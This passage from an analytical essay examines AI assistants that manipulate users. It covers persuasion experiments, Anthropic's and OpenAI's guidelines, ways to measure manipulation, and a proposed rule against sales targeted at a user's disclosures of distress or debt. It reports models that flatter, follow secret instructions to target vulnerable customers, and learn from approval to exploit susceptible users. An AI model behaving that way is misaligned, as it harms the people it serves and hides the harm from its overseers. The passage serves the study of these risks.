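When people saw the manipulation, their trust in the chatbot's intentions also fell sharply, but their intention to act on its advice fell less. People who had the interface still went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages.

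### Consequences for the criteria

A ban on reading personal traits could stop a lender from finding people in debt, but it would still allow the strongest known method of persuasion. An assistant that knew nothing about Ruth could give her 37 claims about mattresses in 15 minutes. In the 2025 experiments, the average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points, and personalisation added less than half a point.

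The evidence is a problem for the reasoning view. Under that view, an assistant should offer facts, so a stream of accurate ones should be acceptable. But if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, the assistant would do badly on the comparison of sound and unsound arguments. A defender could reply that people were reasoning properly from claims they had no time to check. In that case the problem is that the claims were false, and the mistake view explains it more directly, because the assistant gave people false beliefs.

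An honesty rule may therefore do more good than protecting any single trait. Unlike a protected variable, it restricts what the system may write, whoever is reading, so an inspector could check an assistant's claims about mattresses without knowing anything about Ruth. But the rule would miss many of the replies to goodbyes, since a plea or a question often contains no factual claim to check.

The experiments on hidden aims point to a weakness in laws that target techniques. An authority that looked only for recognised psychological tactics would have missed the assistant that did as much harm without them, though it might have called the hidden aim deceptive. The results give some support to judging an assistant by whose interests it serves. They also suggest that an auditor should check the assistant's instructions and its owner's commissions before counting appeals to guilt.

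Limiting the AI to a human pace reduced persuasion without anyone having to decide which traits to protect. But the limit would also slow down good advice. A user who asked how to clear her debts would probably want the full answer at once.

### What short experiments leave out

These experiments show much less about undue influence, because the participants had no history with the AI. The experiments also measured opinions about particular issues, which are easier to change back than a person's values.

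The effect of a single conversation mostly fades. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new decision about donating, roughly four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

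Ruth talks to her assistant most nights. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten conversations would move her by 19 points. But later conversations might only repeat what she had already heard, and an experiment with one conversation can't show whether the effects would add up.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people were easier to keep in a conversation after they had been talking for longer. Among 1,160 Americans, hinting at something left unsaid worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. The tactic evidently doesn't need a close relationship, but a 15-minute conversation is weak evidence about the effects of five months of use. The eight-week political experiment lasted much longer, but its main result concerns a policy opinion, and someone could keep all her political views while losing the habit of making decisions without help.

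To study dependence, researchers would need to assign people to assistants that encourage different degrees of reliance, follow them for a year or so, and check whether they still noticed bad advice and consulted their friends. It would be hard to justify giving lonely people the version most likely to harm them. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health made them vulnerable to distress. That was the right precaution, but it probably excluded some of the people most likely to become dependent.

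## Writing and testing limits for assistants

A video feed chooses from a limited stock of existing videos, and engineers can label each one, lower its score or remove it. An assistant writes its own sentences, so nobody can review them all in advance, and the same words can be harmless in one conversation but not in another. For example, "You deserve a proper night's sleep" is friendly when Ruth asks whether to leave a party early, but it is a sales pitch when the assistant says it at ten past one, just before quoting a price.

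### Why beliefs can't be off-limits

Nearly every useful answer changes what the user believes, so a path-specific objective that protected Ruth's beliefs would work as badly for her assistant as for a tutoring app. The assistant would get no reward even for telling her that her credit cards charge 22% interest.

Engineers may find it hard to protect Ruth's preferences while leaving her beliefs open to influence, because a new belief can change what she wants. If the assistant tells her that courses like the $90-a-month sleep coaching cost about $200 a year elsewhere, she may no longer want the coaching. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate cleanly enough to draw as two nodes in a causal diagram, and that an AI system may not represent them separately.

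Trust can't be off-limits either, because honest advisers also earn it and rely on it. Developers have therefore mostly written plain-language instructions on how an assistant should treat people, and trained their models to follow those instructions.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it precedence over its other guidance.

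Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mostly on Claude's judgment. Anthropic accepts that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. But rules also fail in situations nobody foresaw, and Anthropic suspects that narrow ones can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about its own protection than about the people it talks to.

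Anthropic does give something close to a list of off-limits manipulation tactics. It lets other companies, which it calls operators, build products on Claude and restrict what it does. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should by default never "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", for example by creating false urgency, exploiting emotions, making threats or using dishonest persuasion techniques.

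This combines a ban on techniques with the interest-based view. An inspector could find false urgency in a transcript by checking whether the introductory price really ended at two. "Exploiting emotions" is harder to judge, because the chart of Ruth's debts also works partly by alarming her. The words "against their own interests" seem to leave room for manipulating people for their own good, as the stop-smoking chatbot did. But Anthropic also asks Claude almost never to deceive anyone and not to pursue hidden agendas, which would rule out most such help.

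Anthropic's criterion for dependence is close to meta-preferences. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, unless the person has said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. By this standard, Ruth's assistant could talk to her most nights, as long as it also took an interest in the people she might meet. A fixed limit of an hour a night would be much easier to check, but it would cut off some people who had good reason to continue and would not help others who were already too dependent after twenty minutes.

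Claude should also respect users' right to "make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If it disagrees with how someone wants to fix a bug, it can say so, but it should then try to fix the bug their way. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. These instructions conflict when Ruth wants to buy something she can't afford, and the constitution leaves Claude to weigh them.

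Claude gives operators the benefit of the doubt, much as a new employee does an employer. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume the airline has a business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. Operators may limit or adjust Claude's help, but they may not use Claude against the people it is talking to.

That distinction is sensible but hard to apply to the airline in Jiang and colleagues' tests. An instruction to promote vouchers looks like ordinary marketing, and it turns the assistant against the user only when the customer badly needs the cash. The operator wrote the instruction before that customer arrived. A list of forbidden operator instructions would therefore have to ban voucher promotions altogether or miss this case.

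### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This is a more demanding form of the rational-agency criterion, since a model could leave Ruth's reasoning intact without strengthening it.

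The Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the latter risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to overlooked facts or to more time to think. The model can raise these points, for instance with someone about to send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

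Anthropic has Claude estimate what a person would endorse on reflection, and uses that estimate to decide whether their reliance is acceptable. In OpenAI's passage, the model prompts the user to reflect, and the user decides. Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant could remind Ruth at ten past one that three weeks ago she asked for help cutting her monthly payments. If she still wants the coaching, it places the order. The reminder protects her from forgetting, but does little against present bias, because she usually knows what she is doing at midnight.

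Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. The angry email seems to be one of these, since few people would mind the reminder. A harder example would have been a lonely user who, after careful thought, prefers the assistant to her friends.

The revision also adds a section on memories and earlier conversations, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes as the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a user's history to adjust its answers without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. This gives the model broad permission to read what Ruth has disclosed. Silent use makes conversations less awkward, since few people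 want to be reminded of their debts when they ask about something unrelated, but it also means that Ruth can't tell whether her debts affected a recommendation.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the Spec contains public commitments about training intent and deployment that go beyond directly measurable behaviour. Outsiders can't check those commitments by reading conversations.

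### Measuring manipulation

Testing whether a model obeys a ban on manipulation requires deciding what to measure. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper describes four things that definitions of manipulation draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and reviews ways to measure each, but it doesn't offer a single definition.

The usual tool for finding incentives is Everitt and colleagues' path test, but the reward is only part of what shapes a language model. The model can learn to guilt-trip people from novels and web pages even if nobody rewards it for doing so. It may also fail to act on a real incentive because it had too little data or training to learn how. When the paper appeared, nobody had applied causal diagrams to language models, and it isn't obvious what the nodes should be when a single reply can affect someone's mood, beliefs and plans.

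Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and make no claim about whether it has a mind. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more exact definition based on criminal law. Under it, Ruth's assistant intends her to buy the coaching if it could have written something else, can observe the purchase, foresees that its message will cause the purchase, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to test because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its weights, where testers can't easily read it.

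Testers could instead change the consequences and see whether the behaviour follows. If an assistant usually makes its pitch late at night, researchers could continue its training with simulated users who buy more readily at lunchtime. If the pitches move to lunchtime, the assistant was probably timing them to make sales. Carroll and colleagues suggest a test along these lines, based on earlier work on identifying agents. But there is no agreed threshold for how much adaptation counts as intent, and a good tutor would also change its timing if students learned better at noon. Ignoring intent is also a problem, because a system that produced one manipulative line while trying out replies at random would count as a manipulator.

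Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but they may be wrong about how the system works, and a question like "Did the assistant try to make you feel guilty?" encourages them to answer yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do. But Ruth might correctly predict that her assistant will recommend the coaching again tomorrow without knowing about the commission. Carroll and colleagues find no general answer to which kind of ignorance matters: not knowing how the system decides, how its developer trained it, or whether a system is operating at all.

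For harm, they discuss a definition from a 2022 paper by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. This requires a comparison, and for an assistant there are several. Suppose that without any assistant, Ruth would have bought nothing and gone on sleeping five hours a night. The coaching might then leave her better off, even at $1,080 a year. With an honest assistant, she would have bought a similar course for $200:

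> extra cost compared with an honest assistant = $1,080 − $200 = $880

Choosing between these comparisons means judging what Ruth was entitled to expect, which can't be settled by experiment. Some researchers have tried to avoid such judgments by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but by that definition a tutoring app is manipulative too.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people unintentionally. They think precautions are probably warranted. Testers have since gained more evidence of intent from language models that plan in writing, like the chatbot in Smith and colleagues' experiment, but the other three problems have changed less.

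### What training on approval teaches

Training can reward behavior that written instructions forbid. Carroll and colleagues expected in 2023 that a model trained on people's ratings would have an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation. They suggested that models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because an authoritative tone persuades raters to approve the answer.

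This learning can be very selective. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, singled out the susceptible 2% of its simulated users. This is possible because a model's reply depends on the conversation so far, so training doesn't have to produce one manner that suits everybody. If something in the text shows that a user is dependent, the model can gain approval by encouraging that user without losing any from other users.

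The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users in general. OpenAI's specification already prohibited sycophancy, so *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' written specifications, cites the update as an example of the gaps that remain. Flattery aimed at one user in fifty would have been harder to notice because it would have produced far fewer complaints.

After the update, OpenAI said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people later regret. It would do less for someone like Alice, who ended up content with her bad diet.

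More recent evidence comes from deployed models. The thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggest that real users give feedback that could teach a model to single out vulnerable people. Most of the models in Jiang and colleagues' tests targeted vulnerable customers, but they were following a secret instruction. The tests therefore show that current models can identify vulnerable people from a sentence or two, not that they learned to do so from users' approval. GPT-5.4-mini went easier on customers short of money, which suggests that developers have some control over this behavior. Neither study shows that a deployed model learned it from real users' ratings, and showing that would require access to a company's training records.

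### How averages hide harm to a few users

Suppose an update teaches an assistant to encourage bad decisions in 60% of its conversations with the susceptible 2% of its users, and changes nothing for the other 98%. Before the update, both groups approved of 80% of their conversations. The susceptible users like the encouragement and now approve of 95%. If everyone has the same number of conversations:

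> average approval = (98% × 80%) + (2% × 95%) = 80.3%
>
> harmful conversations = 2% × 60% = 1.2%

The harm has raised average approval. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations chosen at random has about a 30% chance of finding no harmful ones, and might well dismiss a single one as a fluke. The model's safety score would also look good, at 98.8%. A company might even prefer this model to one that makes trivial mistakes in 3% of its conversations, with users of any kind.

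Reporting the worst-rated conversations wouldn't help, since the people at risk give high ratings. The company could break the results down by group, but it would first have to find out which of its users are lonely, dependent or in debt. Jiang and colleagues' method of paired messages avoids that step, because testers write both customers' messages themselves. But testers can only try the cues they think of. A model might have learned to recognise exhaustion from typing errors, or loneliness from messages sent on Christmas Day.

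### A rule for Ruth's assistant

A workable rule probably has to be much narrower than "do not manipulate". This one concerns sales:

> When the company gains from a sale, the assistant may not use what a user has disclosed about distress, loneliness or money trouble to make the sale more likely.

The protected feature is what Ruth has disclosed about these troubles. The assistant may not read these disclosures for one particular purpose, but it may still use them to comfort her, suggest the choir or explain her credit-card interest. It doesn't have to avoid changing her beliefs or earning her trust.

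There are two exceptions. The assistant may use a disclosure to argue against a purchase, as GPT-5.4-mini did with the seat. It may also use one when the user asks for a product to deal with the trouble they disclosed. For example, if Ruth asks which sleep courses suit someone with her debts, the assistant can answer as long as it states the commission and includes courses that pay no commission.

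To test the rule, the company would write pairs of conversations that differ only in one disclosure, and run each version 1,000 times. Suppose the assistant promotes the coaching in 12% of conversations where the user mentions no trouble. The other results are invented as well:

| What the user discloses | Share of conversations with a promotion | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 19% | +7 points | Fails |
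| Loneliness | 12% | None | Passes |
| Money trouble | 5% | −7 points | Passes |

With this many runs, chance alone would rarely move a figure by more than about 3 points, so the company could set the limit there. It has to apply the limit to each disclosure separately, because the three figures average 12%, the same as the rate for users with no trouble. An assistant judged on that average would pass while targeting people in distress.

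The assistant could also keep the rate of promotions the same and change their wording. Testers should show reviewers only the promotions and ask them to guess which trouble the user had disclosed. If the reviewers do better than chance, the assistant is using the disclosure in its pitch. Some pairs should begin with months of invented conversation, because a model may treat a user who has long confided in it differently from a stranger.

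An assistant that pushed the overpriced coaching equally hard on everyone would pass all of these tests, because the rule covers only targeting. Consumer law or a duty of loyalty would have to address problems other than targeting.

It would also misjudge some good advice. Suppose Ruth owes $6,000 at 22% and mentions that she is worried about it. A lender that pays the company a commission would refinance the debt at 10% for a fee of $120:

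> saving in the first year = $6,000 × (22% − 10%) − $120 = $600

Ruth hasn't asked for a loan because she doesn't know she could get one at that rate. Her disclosure makes the loan worth recommending, so a good adviser would mention it to her more often than to someone with no debts. The test would record this as a violation. The rule would no longer apply if the company gave up its commission on the loan, but if the company refused, the rule would cost Ruth $600.
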